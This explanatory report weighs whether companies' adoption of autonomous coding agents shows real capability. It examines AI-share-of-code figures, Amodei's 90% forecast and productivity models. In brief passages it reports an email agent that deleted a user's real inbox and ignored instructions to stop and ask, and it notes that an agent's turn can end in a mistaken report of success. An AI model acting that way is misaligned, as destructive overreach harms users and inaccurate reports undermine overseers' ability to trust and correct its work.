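# Industry Adoption of Autonomous Coding Agents as Evidence of Real Capability

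## What coding agents do and why their adoption is offered as evidence

A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits the files of a software project, runs commands and tests, and repeats these steps until the task is done or it stops. Two of the best known are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where developers store and share code, sells another called Copilot. Coding agents became everyday products in the first half of 2025. Since then, the companies that build them and many that buy them have reported that AI writes most of their code, and sales of the agents have grown very fast.

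These reports bear on a wider dispute about AI. Some people argue that current AI methods produce systems that do well on tests but badly on unsupervised real work. Others reply that businesses would not keep paying for software that could not do the job. To judge that reply, it helps to know what a coding agent does with a task and how much work people still do around it.

### From bug report to release

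Suppose customers of an online shop complain that the site rejects valid discount codes typed in lower case. A developer records the complaint as an issue, an entry in the project's list of things to fix, and assigns it to Copilot as they would to a colleague. According to Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot coding agent tasks*, the agent then creates a branch, a separate version of the code where changes don't affect the main one. It opens a draft pull request, a proposed set of changes that people will review before it joins the main code, and then starts work on a machine in the cloud.

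*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents on GitHub, defines a coding agent as a language model in a loop, with tools and a goal. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, can only produce text, so a program called the harness connects it to tools. The harness sends the model the task and a list of the tools. If the model's reply contains a request to run a command, the harness runs it, adds the output to the text so far and queries the model again.

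Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code lists six typical steps for fixing failing tests: run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. An agent would fix the discount bug in much the same way, but it may have to write a test first. The shop probably has no test for lower-case codes, since one would have caught the bug. The agent saves its edits as commits, which are changes to the code with descriptions attached, and requests a review.

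*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an OpenAI engineer's account of the company's coding agent, uses "turn" to mean everything the agent does between a person's instruction and its next stop. A turn can include hundreds of tool requests. It ends when the model produces a message to the user instead of another request, and that message may be a question or a mistaken report of success. A long turn therefore doesn't show that the agent finished a long task. A model can also take in only so much text at once, so on long jobs the harness replaces the earlier record with a summary. Anthropic warns users that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost when this happens.

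People take over at the pull request. A reviewer reads the changes and either rejects them, asks for corrections, or merges them, which means accepting them into the main code. In projects that require formal approvals, the approval of the developer who requested the work does not count, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, so a second person has to review it. The changes reach customers only when the team packages a release, a version of the software for its users.

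Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, model this path as a production line with six layers: lines of code, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. Each layer combines the output of the one below, which takes additional work on review, coordination and design decisions. Evidence about agents comes from every layer, which is one reason it seems to conflict. A company that counts lines of code is measuring the first layer, where Demirer and colleagues find large gains that shrink to modest ones by release.

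### Three generations of tools

AI coding tools differ widely in how much work they leave to the developer. Autocomplete came first. When GitHub launched Copilot in June 2022, it suggested the next piece of code as the developer typed. With autocomplete, the developer still builds the program line by line, but faster.

Agents that work alongside a developer, which Demirer and colleagues call sync agents, began to appear in early 2025. The developer types a request, and the agent edits several files, runs the code and revises its work while the developer watches, approves changes and remains responsible for adding them to the project. Async agents take a whole task and work on it unsupervised, producing commits and a pull request. GitHub introduced its own on 19 May 2025, and the discount bug described above went to an async agent. In Demirer and colleagues' scheme, even async agents have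 no part in the last two layers, projects and releases.

The distinction between working alongside a user and working alone has become less clear. Claude Code and Codex can do either, depending on the size of the task, how closely the user follows along, and the settings. Claude Code has a manual mode that asks before each file edit or shell command, and an auto mode in which a classifier, a second AI component, reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones without asking the user. In current versions, auto mode is the default for interactive terminal sessions. A figure for "users of Claude Code" therefore includes both people who check every step and people who check almost none.

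Sellers of coding agents advise customers to give them fairly simple tasks. Microsoft recommends the Copilot agent for well-scoped changes of low to medium complexity, such as bug fixes, small features and documentation. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* suggests assigning it straightforward issues from the backlog so that developers have more time for complex or creative work. Customers who follow this advice will have good results to report, but mostly on easier tasks.

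### The sceptical thesis

Sceptics argue that systems built by current methods look capable on tests but cannot act reliably on their own in real work. They disagree about why.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and three co-authors, contains some of the most systematic measurements. The researchers tested agents built on 14 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released over 18 months. They ran each task five times with reworded instructions, and introduced faults into the tools. Accuracy, the average rate of success, rose substantially over the period, but reliability, which includes succeeding every time and recognising one's own errors, rose only modestly. Scores for consistent outcomes ranged from 30% to 75%, and on one benchmark most models' stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better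 than chance. For autonomous work where errors have serious consequences, the researchers want success rates between 99.9% and 99.999%, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach them.

It is unclear how far this applies to coding agents. The two benchmarks cover general assistant tasks and simulated customer service, not programming, and coding agents often have a test suite that catches some of their mistakes. All 14 models also predate February 2026. Rabanser and colleagues raise objections themselves, including that a straight-line projection of their trend reaches full reliability in three years. They reject that projection because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

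The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) attributes the problem to learning. He argues that the tasks in a job differ from person to person and from day to day, so no fixed set of skills built in beforehand can automate even one job. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, blames the models themselves. Newport, a computer scientist, quotes him in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* describing agents as "clumsy tools on top of clumsy tools" that will never deliver what their makers promise. Newport agrees that coding agents had become impressive by 2025 but complains that nothing comparable appeared for other work. He cites an OpenAI agent that spent fourteen minutes failing to pick a value from a drop-down menu.

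Goldman (2026) reported an example of the kind of failure sceptics have in mind. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had run an agent on a test inbox for weeks without trouble. When she gave it her real inbox, it deleted the contents and ignored instructions to stop and ask first. This is a single case, and it involves email, where no test suite catches an agent's mistakes before they take effect.

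Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, take a position that is easily confused with the sceptical thesis. They describe software work as a sandwich in which people decide what to build, someone or something builds it, and people deliver the result and take responsibility for it. Agents have shrunk the middle layer, they say, but better agents will not remove the outer two. They also call today's AI unreliable, but their main argument does not depend on that, and most of it would hold even if agents were proven to write excellent code.

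### The argument from adoption

Against the sceptics stands an argument that people rarely write out in full. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Firms spend their own money and staff time on coding agents.
2. They can see the results.
3. Having seen the results, they keep buying more.
4. Firms that can see results do not keep buying more of a tool that does no real work.
5. So coding agents do real work.

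Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, comes close to saying outright that adoption is evidence of capability in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Patel raised a study in which developers felt faster with AI but were slower. Amodei replied that a company under Anthropic's commercial pressure has "zero time for bullshit", and that it sees its productivity every few months in the form of a new model. He also pointed to revenue that had grown about tenfold a year.

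Others cite use itself as proof. *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Gustav Söderström, co-chief executive of Spotify, told investors that the company's best developers had not written a line of code since December. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, said much the same about himself. Matt Shumer, who heads the AI company OthersideAI, wrote a widely read essay about describing the software he wanted and leaving an agent to build and test it. Marcus called the essay "weaponized hype" and noted that it contained no data on errors. In July 2026 the investor Tomasz Tunguz plotted productivity multipliers reported by studies and companies and argued that the gains were large, though he says in a footnote that the curve is illustrative rather than statistical.

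Amodei and Cherny sell the product, and Tunguz invests in technology companies. Söderström is a customer, which makes him a more credible source, but he was speaking on an earnings call. None of this makes them wrong, but it means the argument relies heavily on its second premise, which is weaker than it looks. To measure the gain from agents, Anthropic would have to compare a model's actual launch date with the date the same staff would have launched it without agents, which it cannot observe.

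Widespread use of AI coding tools has also accompanied very different results at different firms. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software developers, reported data from the researcher Laura Tacho in which 92% of developers used these tools at least monthly. Poorly run organisations had twice as many incidents, while well-run ones had half as many.

### Four meanings of real capability

Suppose the argument succeeds. "Real work" could still mean any of four things, and the discount bug can tell them apart.

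The weakest claim is that people accept the code, meaning that a reviewer reads the fix and merges it. A stronger claim is that the agent finishes the task without help. Acceptance does not show this, because the reviewer may have sent the fix back three times, or the developer may have told the agent which file to open. Amodei himself calls the share of code that AI writes a "very weak criterion", far below having models do whole software tasks.

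A third claim is that the organisation produces more than it otherwise would. An agent could fix every bug unaided and the company might still ship no more software if its two senior developers were already spending all day on reviews. Conversely, a team could get more done with an agent that constantly needs correcting, provided the corrections take less time than the coding did.

The fourth claim, that the ability extends beyond software, matters most to the general dispute about AI. Coding may be a poor guide to other work. Nolan cites the journalist Jeremy Kahn's point that automated testing makes coding unusually easy to automate, and Patel adds that a codebase is a written memory of the project, which few other jobs have. Amodei replies that training on tasks with checkable answers already improves models on tasks without them. If he is right, success in coding is an early sign of what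 will happen elsewhere. Adoption by software teams cannot show whether the ability extends to other work, since they are buying the agent for software.

### Why adoption can mislead

Adoption can outpace capability because managers may buy agents when competitors do, or order staff to use them. At the payments company Block, whose founder credited AI when he announced 4,000 layoffs, the data scientist Naoko Takeda wrote that management had "shoved AI down everyone's throats" and that she saw very limited gains. Narayanan and Kapoor quote her in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, alongside a survey of more than 1,000 executives in which 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI and 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had put to use. Executives who cut staff because of what they expect from AI will presumably buy software for the same reason. An essay at Schneier on Security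 describes leaders who urge their teams to use agents and then struggle to find any benefit. If suppliers charge less than an agent costs to run, customers may also keep buying one that would not be worth its full cost.

Adoption can also lag behind capability. Amodei says that before a large company can use Claude Code, lawyers and security staff must clear it, and executives must justify the expense and plan a rollout to perhaps 3,000 developers. A start-up adopts the same product many months earlier. Even after purchase, users may give an agent less autonomy than it could handle, a gap known as deployment overhang. Low adoption figures can also be misleading. In 2025, much of the press repeated the claim that 95% of corporate AI pilots fail, but Wiblin checked the underlying report and found that 80% of the companies surveyed had never piloted a custom AI tool, while over 90% of staff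 regularly used chatbots such as ChatGPT.

Both sides can misuse these explanations by applying them only to evidence they dislike. An enthusiast can count fast adoption as proof that the agents are capable but blame slow adoption on paperwork, while a sceptic can count only the slow adoption as proof and attribute the rest to mandates. Patel accuses enthusiasts of making such excuses, and calls talk of slow diffusion "cope" for things the models cannot do. He points out that companies hire people all the time, though hiring a person is far more trouble than adopting a model.

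One way to test the two explanations is to look at buyers with no procurement department to slow them down. The start-ups Amodei cites are one such group, and their early adoption of Claude Code fits his account. Patel, another such buyer, has spent years building AI tools for text tasks on his podcast, such as picking the best clips from a transcript, but he still hires people to do them.

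## What companies say about the share of code written by AI

Companies that use coding agents often report an AI share of code, the percentage of their code that they attribute to AI under some counting rule. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, the shares reported by leading AI developers rose from about a quarter to more than four fifths. However, executives seldom state the counting rule, and two companies that work the same way could honestly report very different shares under different rules.

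### Google's figures from 2024 to 2026

Google has reported its share repeatedly. On 29 October 2024, Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, told investors that AI was producing over 25% of the company's new code, which engineers then checked before accepting it, according to the company transcript quoted by Futurism. McKenna (2024) reported that critics had accused the technology giants of talking up AI on earnings calls while reporting no tangible effect on productivity or savings.

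By April 2025 the figure had passed 30%, but it is less clear what it measured. CRN's *Google Q1 2025 Earnings* reported it as the share of employees who accept AI-suggested code. A company where 30% of employees each accepted one suggestion a week would have almost no AI-written code. This was probably a slip, because CRN presented the figure as an update of October's 25%, which was a share of code. Pichai was also imprecise. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman, according to a transcript on Amplenote, that around 30% of code used "AI-generated suggestions or whatever it is". He thought the increase in Google's engineering speed was more important.

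In Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call*, on 29 October 2025, chief financial officer Anat Ashkenazi spoke of "nearly half of all code generated by AI". In the *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, in February 2026, she said that "about 50% of our codes are written by agents, coding agents", and that Google's engineers then review them. The share had barely changed, but she now attributed the code to coding agents rather than to AI in general. It seems more likely that she was using "agents" loosely, since otherwise agents would have had to displace nearly every other AI coding tool at Google within about three months. Taken literally, her February statement would be much stronger evidence of autonomous work than her October one.

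On 22 April 2026, Pichai announced that AI now generated 75% of Google's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, with engineers still approving it. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) reports that he called the workflow "truly agentic", with engineers supervising autonomous digital teams. It also says that Meta was aiming for a similar share by the middle of the year, and that outsiders can hardly check Google's claims about how fast the work goes.

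After that the series seems to stop. In July, Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, gave investors no newer share and instead described one project, in which a team working on the Chrome browser expected to do two years of work in three months by using models to restructure its code. In October, according to Fraga (2026), in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*, Pichai said that the percentage had lost its relevance and that Google now tracks productivity and quality. The change is reasonable, because a share of 75% can rise by only 25 percentage points however much the models improve, but it also means Google doesn't have to report a plateau.

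### Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and others

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in April 2025 that AI wrote about 30% of the company's code, and the business-software company Salesforce has given a similar figure. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) cites both figures as a contrast to the leading AI developers. For OpenAI, it cites only personal testimony. A researcher there who posts under the name Roon wrote, "100%, I don't write code anymore," but one person's account doesn't establish the share for the whole company.

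Nolan's article also gives two incompatible figures for the share of Anthropic's code written by AI. Cherny wrote in January 2026 that Claude had written all of his code for more than two months, including 22 pull requests in one day and 27 the day before. He put the share across the rest of the company at "pretty much 100%". An Anthropic spokesperson said the company-wide share was between 70% and 90%, and about 90% for Claude Code's own code.

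*When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's later essay on how far AI already speeds up the company's research, gives a more careful number. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges, up from the low single digits before Claude Code's first release in February 2025.

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, reports a higher share, 95%, but it counts code written "with AI". Block reports that its autonomous tool makes 15% of the changes to its production software, the software its customers use. Block's percentage is the smallest of these but arguably the best evidence of autonomy, because it excludes code that developers wrote themselves with some help from AI.

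### What the percentage counts

In its simplest form, the share is

S = A / (A + H)

where A is the amount of code that AI wrote in some period and H is the amount that people wrote. How much people wrote before they had AI does not enter into it.

Suppose a team writes 1,000 lines of code a week by hand, then adopts an agent and merges another 4,000 lines a week from it. If the team still writes its own 1,000 lines, it can truthfully report that AI writes 80% of its code, although the agent has replaced no human work. A team that still produces only 1,000 lines a week but has the agent write 800 of them can report the same percentage.

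| Team | Hand-written lines before | Hand-written lines after | AI lines | Total after | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds AI code on top | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 80% |
| Replaces old work | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 80% |
| Does some of each | 1,000 | 500 | 2,000 | 2,500 | 80% |

Most companies are probably like the last team. Anthropic's staff say they have largely stopped typing code, but they also use Claude for jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Such work raises AI's share of the code without replacing any code that people would have written. The share doesn't measure how much the additional code is worth, and neither does the volume of code merged, which Anthropic claims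 is now eight times as much for its engineers as in 2024.

EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) points out that Google's 50% and 75% figures both refer only to new code. If a company has ten million lines of existing code and adds one million in a year, 75% of them written by AI, then AI has written 750,000 of the eleven million lines, or about 7%.

A company also has to choose a unit. Google Research's *AI in software engineering at Google* gives the company's rule for autocomplete, which divides the characters that developers accept from AI suggestions by the sum of those characters and the ones that developers type. Pasted text does not count. If a developer types 600 characters, accepts 400 from autocomplete and pastes in 1,000 from elsewhere in the project, Google's rule gives an AI share of 40%, while a rule that counted everything in the file would give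 20%. If the pasted text came from a chatbot instead, the true share would be 70%. It isn't clear whether the figures that Pichai and Ashkenazi gave investors follow Google's autocomplete rule, which would need changing before it could cover agents, since they edit whole files.

The share of lines and the share of changes can differ even more. Suppose a team merges ten changes in a week. An agent makes one, a project-wide renaming that touches 1,800 lines, and developers make the other nine, at 50 lines each. The agent has written 80% of the lines and made 10% of the changes, and the developers have very likely done most of the thinking. The example is plausible, since Google's engineers use its models to restructure and migrate old code as well as to write new features, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. Migrations often involve many small, repetitive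 edits. In a share of lines, each of those edits counts as much as a line that took someone an afternoon to work out.

The reported share also depends on whether a company counts code that never reaches a product. Developers write short scripts to rename files, draw a graph or test an idea, run them once and throw them away. Agents write such scripts constantly, often when nobody has asked for one, because they do many tasks by running scripts. A company that counts these scripts will report a higher share than one that counts only merged code.

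"Written by AI" can mean anything from an agent taking a task and returning a finished pull request to a developer writing a function and accepting the last few words of each line from autocomplete. Google's first figure, 25% in October 2024, predates the spread of coding agents and so can't be evidence for them, yet people often present the rise to 75% as one curve. Part of that rise may come from a change in the kind of tool, which would make the later figures more impressive, and part may come from a change in what Google counts.

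Finally, the company needs a way to tell which code AI wrote. A code editor can record that a developer accepted a suggestion, and an agent can mark its own commits. But if an engineer rewrites half of an agent's change before merging it, the whole change may still be counted as the agent's. If a developer copies code from a chatbot and commits it under their own name, the company undercounts AI's share. Surveys avoid the problem by asking developers to estimate their own AI share, but as EconoTimes notes, the estimates cover different people and different work, so averaging them with Google's number wouldn't give a figure for the industry.

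### The forecast that AI would write 90% of code

One dispute about an AI share depended on almost all of these choices. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months, and said that within twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote practically all of it. He did not say whose code he meant, but he added that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the overall design decisions.

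The six months ended in September 2025. That month Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic, and complained that people thought his forecast had failed because the company hadn't fired 90% of its engineers. About a month later he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it works with. Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all code at Anthropic. Amodei said it was true on many teams, but "not uniformly". News articles reported the 90% figure, mostly without that qualification.

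Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined the claim shortly afterwards. Redwood, which studies the safety of AI systems, judged the forecast generously. It applied the forecast only to Anthropic, since a forecast about all professional programming would have looked much worse. It counted merged code that human employees write or might have written, and excluded material that models produce in bulk to train other models. It also counted in full any AI code added on top of what employees wrote themselves, so Anthropic could have reached 90% in the same way as the team that adds 4,000 AI lines to its own 1,000.

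Even so, Redwood concluded that the forecast had not come true. It estimated that AI wrote around 90% of merged lines on a minority of teams, but "more like 50%" across the company. The company's share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if every script that had been of any use was also counted. Redwood had no access to a count and based these estimates on Amodei's statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees, so the 50% is an informed guess. It is consistent with Amodei's qualification that 90% held only on some teams, since the company average would then almost certainly be lower.

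Redwood's main complaint was that Amodei had called the prediction absolutely true and never clearly corrected the record. It was more charitable about the forecast itself, noting that people tend to drop the "may" from the part about twelve months. It estimated that, on a reasonable definition, AI would reach 90% of the code at Anthropic between December 2025 and June 2026, about nine to fifteen months after the original forecast.

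Anthropic's 2026 essay allows a rough check. In a footnote, the company explains that its leadership's public estimate of 90% or more includes scripts and experimental code, while its figure of more than 80% covers only lines merged to production that it can attribute to Claude. Redwood had drawn the same distinction. Anthropic adds that the 80% figure is probably too low, because its attribution system misses some of Claude's work and some of the remaining lines were generated by non-AI programs rather than written by people.

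A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that of 1,000 merged lines, Claude wrote 880, conventional tools generated 70, and people typed 50, but the system credits Claude with only 820. The company would report 82%, although Claude wrote about 95% of the lines that came from either Claude or a person (880 of 930).

Amodei's forecast may have come true on a strict count by May 2026, around eight months after his deadline, but the published figures can't settle it. They do show that it had not come true when he said it had. They also weaken the argument that the missed deadline proved the forecast was hype. If Redwood was about right, the share of lines written by AI at Anthropic rose from half in October 2025 to more than 80% seven months later.

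### Incentives and checks

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all sell coding tools, and saying that AI writes a high share of their own code helps advertise them. Alphabet also has investors to reassure. When Ashkenazi gave the 50% figure in February 2026, the company had just told investors it would spend $175 billion to $185 billion that year, mainly on computing equipment, and an analyst had asked what efficiencies would help pay for it. She also gave her October figure in reply to a question about offsetting the cost of new data centres. Redwood points to two motives for Amodei: he would like his prediction to have been right, and he would like people to think AI is progressing fast.

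Pressure on staff to use AI can raise the share even if no one exaggerates it. TechSpot reports that Google ties the use of AI tools to performance reviews in some cases, which gives engineers a reason to let the AI write a ten-line fix that would have been quicker to type themselves. Redwood suspects something similar at Anthropic, where employees might use Claude as much as they can to learn its habits and test the product. Anthropic says it does not reward people for the number of lines they write, which removes one reason to pad the total but doesn't affect a preference for using Claude. 环球网's *宣传与实操脱节，谷歌内部吐槽AI编程短板* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the technology site 404 Media, describes Google engineers who have used the company's AI coding tools and doubt that the tools are as useful as managers say.

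But some kinds of statement are less likely to be wrong. Redwood puts little trust in Amodei's remarks in conversation, but says that it simply believes specific, precise claims in Anthropic's system cards, the documents that a developer publishes about the testing and risks of a new model, because more mechanisms prevent falsehoods there. It doesn't list them, but presumably several people draft and check such a document, colleagues who know the real number read it, and the wording stays on record. Executives also run a legal risk if they knowingly mislead investors, though a phrase as loose as "generated by AI" would be hard to prove false.

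Anthropic's own numbers support Redwood's view. Cherny said "pretty much 100%", but a spokesperson answering for the company said 70% to 90%. The leadership's 90% became "more than 80%" when the company put in writing what the figure covered. Anthropic also concedes in the essay that its count of lines per engineer overstates the real gain. A company that cared only about impressing readers would have kept the larger numbers and would hardly have made that concession. Still, Anthropic is using the essay to argue that AI is speeding up AI research, and nobody outside the company can repeat the count. It is reasonable to accept that Claude wrote most of Anthropic's merged code by May 2026, and to put little weight on whether the share was 80% or 90%.

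If so, people at Anthropic accept the code. Acceptance is the weakest of the four meanings of real capability, and it doesn't show whether the code held up afterwards.

### Failures in production

If agents were filling products with bad code, companies with a high share of AI-written code should have more outages and faults. Anthropic, which now has an automated Claude reviewer check every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it is merged, has published one relevant analysis. The company ran the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs that later caused incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot's website.

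Anthropic presents its analysis of bugs behind past incidents as a success for Claude, which found mistakes that some of the best engineers in the field had missed. But the company doesn't report how many of the bugs were in code written by people rather than code written by Claude and approved by people. It also doesn't date the incidents, although Claude's share of the company's code rose from a few per cent to more than 80% in fifteen months. The analysis therefore can't show whether AI-written code fails more often than human code. About two thirds of the bugs would also have got past the automated reviewer. The essay doesn't give the reviewer's false alarm rate, which is needed to judge its accuracy because a reviewer that flagged every change would catch every bug.

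Anthropic reports its staff's impressions of code quality in general. Staff don't fully agree, but many believe that Claude's code was still worse than human code at the company in late 2025 and was roughly as good by the time of the essay. If they are right, the fastest-growing part of the code was also the worse part when Amodei was telling Benioff that AI wrote 90% of the code on many teams.

Tracing a failure to AI is difficult even with full access to the records. An agent might write a faulty change that an engineer approves, the tests miss, and the company releases to all its customers at once. The agent made the original mistake, but any of the later steps could have contained it. A company that sells agents will be inclined to blame the approval, and its critics will blame the agent. If AI writes 80% of the code, it should also be involved in about 80% of the failures caused by faulty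 code, even if its code is as good as everyone else's. A report that AI-written code was involved in most of a company's outages would therefore mean little without the share of code written by AI. The useful figure would be failures per thousand changes, measured separately for agents and people on tasks of similar difficulty.

High shares of AI-written code also strain the people who review it. Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck now that the company produces so much more code. Reviewers in that position can let the queue grow, read less carefully, or pass part of the job to an AI reviewer, as Anthropic has done. An AI reviewer closely related to the model that wrote the code may well miss some of the same mistakes. How a company handles the extra review work probably matters as much as the share itself, which would fit Laura Tacho's data on incidents at well-run and badly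 run organisations.

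## What eight times as much code implies about productivity

The amount of code per person indicates a company's gain in output better than the share of code that AI writes, which can't measure that gain. Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers each merged about eight times as many lines a day as in 2021–2024, but it doesn't claim that they became eight times as productive. The productivity gain depends on what the extra code is worth and on how much of the job was coding to begin with.

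### How Anthropic counts

Lines per engineer stayed flat for the company's first four years. They began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, an independent organisation that tests what AI systems can do, puts them at 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. With the later rise to eight times, lines per engineer more than tripled in two quarters.

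The figure is an average, total code divided by the number of contributors, though Anthropic describes it as the output of "the typical engineer". Suppose ten engineers used to merge 100 lines a day each. If two of them now run many agents and merge 3,600 lines each, while the other eight still merge 100, the average has risen eightfold even though the typical engineer's output hasn't changed. Anthropic's staff poll, described below, makes such an extreme split unlikely.

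Anthropic doesn't combine the eightfold figure with its estimate that Claude writes more than 80% of merged code. Together, they imply that the lines not attributed to Claude, up to 20% of the total, could amount to 1.6 times everything an engineer used to merge (20% of eight). People are very unlikely to have typed them all, since that would mean typing 60% more code than before, and Anthropic's staff say they have largely stopped typing code. This supports Anthropic's own account of the unattributed lines. The ones that conventional programs generated also inflate the eightfold figure, because nobody has to think about them.

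### The staff poll and the system cards

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people across its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, as without any AI. The estimate was for the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic finds it plausible but expects the true uplift, the factor by which AI raises a person's useful output, was somewhat lower. Many respondents may not have thought hard about the biases in such a question.

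Outsiders have been more skeptical. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written when Anthropic had published only the headline number, points out that "four times" could mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, or that AI is as useful as having every employee do everything four times faster, including meetings and thinking. The first claim can be true when the second is far off, because people fill their weeks with tasks that AI has made quick. Redwood's low-confidence guess for the second was 1.55 times.

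METR (2026) judged an earlier Anthropic staff survey to be weak evidence because of its small sample, its framing and the general difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. In comments printed in Anthropic's September system card, METR added that the fourfold self-reports for Mythos Preview may have been too high. Before Mythos Preview, Amodei estimated the total speed-up from coding models at perhaps 15–20% in his February interview with Patel.

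Anthropic's official estimates of the effect on its research as a whole are much lower than its staff's. In the April system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic put the effect on overall progress at less than a doubling. It also reported that the major research contributions staff had credited to the model were all real, but that on investigation they were smaller or different from what people had first thought. Some apparent discoveries were careful execution of a plan that a person had specified. In June, when it released a stronger model, Anthropic still considered the effect "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" and said that the gains were mostly in engineering rather than research judgment.

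Within a few months, the same company reported three figures that can all be true: eight times the code, about four times the output by its staff's estimate, and less than twice the progress.

### From lines of code to useful output

In July 2026, Kwa published a calculation that uses the eightfold figure to estimate how much more research each person gets done. It relies on a production function, a formula that relates output to the amount of each input. The inputs are code and everything else a researcher does, such as planning experiments, interpreting results and writing them up.

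The benefit of having eight times as much code depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. The elasticity is zero for bicycle frames and wheels, since extra wheels are useless without frames, and very high for two brands of petrol. When it is below 1, the scarcer input limits output.

The simplest production function, called Cobb-Douglas, has an elasticity of exactly 1:

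Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

Y is research output, C is the amount of code, N is the amount of other work, and β is the fraction of working time that people spent coding before AI. With an elasticity of 1, people keep dividing their time in the same way however fast coding becomes. If AI speeds up only the coding, N stays where it was and C rises by some factor M. Uplift, U, is output after AI divided by output before:

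U = [(M × C)^β × N^(1−β)] / [C^β × N^(1−β)] = M^β

Kwa sets β at one half, roughly the median of the values that colleagues and others found reasonable. With M = 8, uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

The result depends heavily on β, which Kwa acknowledges is very uncertain. Uplift would be 2, the cube root of 8, if researchers spent only a third of their time coding before AI, and about 1.7 if they spent a quarter.

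### Why the elasticity hardly matters

Nobody knows the elasticity for AI research, so Kwa also uses a more general function that allows any value. It needs one more quantity, g, the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding. Writing σ for the elasticity, and assuming that people divide their time in the most productive way, two equations hold:

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1−β)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

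Because M is known to be 8, the equations give both the speed-up and the uplift for any assumed elasticity. Some of Kwa's results are below.

| Elasticity | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1.0 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2.0 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3.0 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, someone who used to code for 20 hours of a 40-hour week would cut coding to about 7 hours and spend 33 on other work, because other work is the bottleneck. To produce eight times as much code in those 7 hours, they would have to code about 23 times as fast as before. At an elasticity of 2, code can replace much of the other work, so they would code for 33 hours, and a speed-up of less than five times would be enough. Overall productivity rises by nearly the same amount in both cases.

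Near an elasticity of 1, the proportional change in uplift is roughly

β(1−β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ−1)

A higher elasticity has two opposing effects in the bracket. It makes any given speed-up more valuable, because people can shift their time towards the work that has become faster (the squared term). But the more people shift towards coding, the smaller the speed-up needed to explain the code they produced (the term with the minus sign). The two terms cancel when ln M is 2, or M = e² ≈ 7.39. At M = 8 the bracket is only 0.08, and uplift stays within 3% of 2.83 for elasticities from 0.5 to 2. Uplift varies so little because Anthropic's figure happens to be close to e².

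Kwa also uses the eightfold figure to argue that the elasticity can't be very low. If code and other work had to be used in fixed proportions, like wheels and frames, making coding instant would only let researchers spend their whole week on other work. With β at one half, that would double the other work, so they could use only twice as much code, and an eightfold rise would be impossible. An elasticity of 0.3 is mathematically possible, but it would require a 114-fold speed-up, with researchers spending 3.5% of their time coding, which Kwa finds implausible.

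### When AI mostly speeds up the easy code

Agents probably help more with a plotting script than with the code that runs a large experiment, but the reasoning so far treats every line as equal. In the second model, Kwa therefore divides code into low-stakes and high-stakes work that can't easily replace each other, and assumes that the speed-up on high-stakes code is only the cube root of the speed-up on low-stakes code. For example, if AI lets people write low-stakes code 27 times faster, it lets them write high-stakes code 3 times faster.

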